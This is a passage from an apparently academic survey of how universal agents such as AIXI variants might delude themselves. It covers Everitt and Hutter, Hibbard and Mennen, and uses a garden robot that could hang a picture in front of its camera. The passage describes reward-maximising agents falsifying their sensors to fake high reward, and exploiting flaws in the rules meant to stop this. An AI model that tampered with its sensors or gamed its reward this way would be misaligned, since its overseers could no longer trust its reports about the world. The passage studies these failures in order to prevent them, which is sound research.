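In the chess example, an unaltered sensor would have a 1/3 probability of reporting 1 after a loss, while the altered one would always do so. The rule forbids altering the sensor, and the agent prefers the neutral result.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions. A reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while the restricted agent could usually choose only honest states. The result covers a single action and reward, and it requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is honest. They suggest deriving C from a few states known to be honest, but leave open how well this works with approximate beliefs.

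### Utility over hidden states

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, bases utility on the agent's model of the world. The agent finds the single most probable model q of its history, and then averages over the sequences z of hidden states that the model might have gone through:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such a utility depends on the entire history because the model does. The utility therefore also fits the general definition, although AIXI would use a mixture of models here.

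In Hibbard's main example, the world has three on-off variables, and the agent sees two of them. It gets a utility of 1 for correctly naming the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value in each cycle. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but then it has to rely on predictions. After 69 cycles, there is only about a 50% chance that the variables have always followed the rule. The agent leaves its sensors alone because it needs them to score well.

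Hibbard argues by example that such agents don't delude themselves, but he doesn't prove that they never do. He also notes an exception. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned the rule places no extra value on further observations, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by overwriting its sensors.

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, keeps the full mixture. Everything that happens depends on the program q that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so Mennen makes utility a function of these and moves it inside the sum over programs:

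a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} Σ_{q : U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m}) · 2^(-ℓ(q))

Two programs can return the same percepts and still have different utilities. For planning, assigning utilities to programs is equivalent to giving each complete history the posterior-weighted average utility of the programs that fit it. For an unlimited lifetime, Mennen bounds u and adds a continuity condition like Wyeth and Hutter's. Without that condition, the agent can choose a policy within a small ε of the highest possible value and follow it forever.

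### Real outcomes and perfect imitations

Suppose a robot has to keep a garden green and sees it through a camera. If the robot waters the garden, the garden is green with probability 0.8. If it instead hangs a perfect picture of a green garden in front of the lens, the camera always shows green, but the garden is green with probability only 0.1.

| Utility is 1 if | Water | Hang the picture | Choice |
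|---|---|---|---|
| The camera shows green | 0.8 | 1 | Picture |
| The camera shows green and the robot hung no picture | 0.8 | 0 | Water |
| The garden is green | 0.8 | 0.1 | Water |

The first row repeats the previous section's problem of the paper in front of the camera, because a utility that depends only on percepts can't distinguish a green garden from a perfect imitation. The utility in the second row also depends on the robot's actions, but it blocks only the trick the designer thought of. Mennen raises this objection to utilities over actions and percepts, arguing that the agent will exploit any flaw in the instructions against self-deception. Dewey's well-designed function would have to recognise every such trick from the history.

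The third row gives the robot the right goal but no way to know when it has achieved it. Suppose the robot can also use an untested spray. Programs with 2/3 of the weight predict that the spray revives the grass, and the rest predict that it kills the grass and coats the lens with a green film. Both groups predict the same percepts from then on, whatever the robot does. Spraying is worth 2/3, which is less than watering, so the robot waters. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it would spray, and if the film were real, the robot could never find out from later percepts. Its belief about the grass would permanently depend on the choice of universal machine, which sets those weights.

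The third row also requires someone to specify what counts as a green garden inside a program. Mennen describes the utility function's task as computing everything that happens in a program and deciding how desirable it is. But a program is a string of unlabeled bits. One program might store every plant, another a compressed description, and a third might calculate only what the camera would show. All three could fit the history, and u has to assign a number to each. Everitt and Hutter see the same difficulty in a neural network, whose internal states its designers may be unable to read.

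Hibbard proposes matching a description, such as a person's name, address and photographs, to a structure in the learned model. The description may match nothing, or several things. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. The argument is fair for bad models, but in the spray example both groups of programs predict every percept correctly and still disagree about the garden.

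Hibbard expects the method to work for agents built for the physical world, where designers know roughly what the model will contain. He concedes that it will not work in arbitrary environments, which AIXI's mixture covers.
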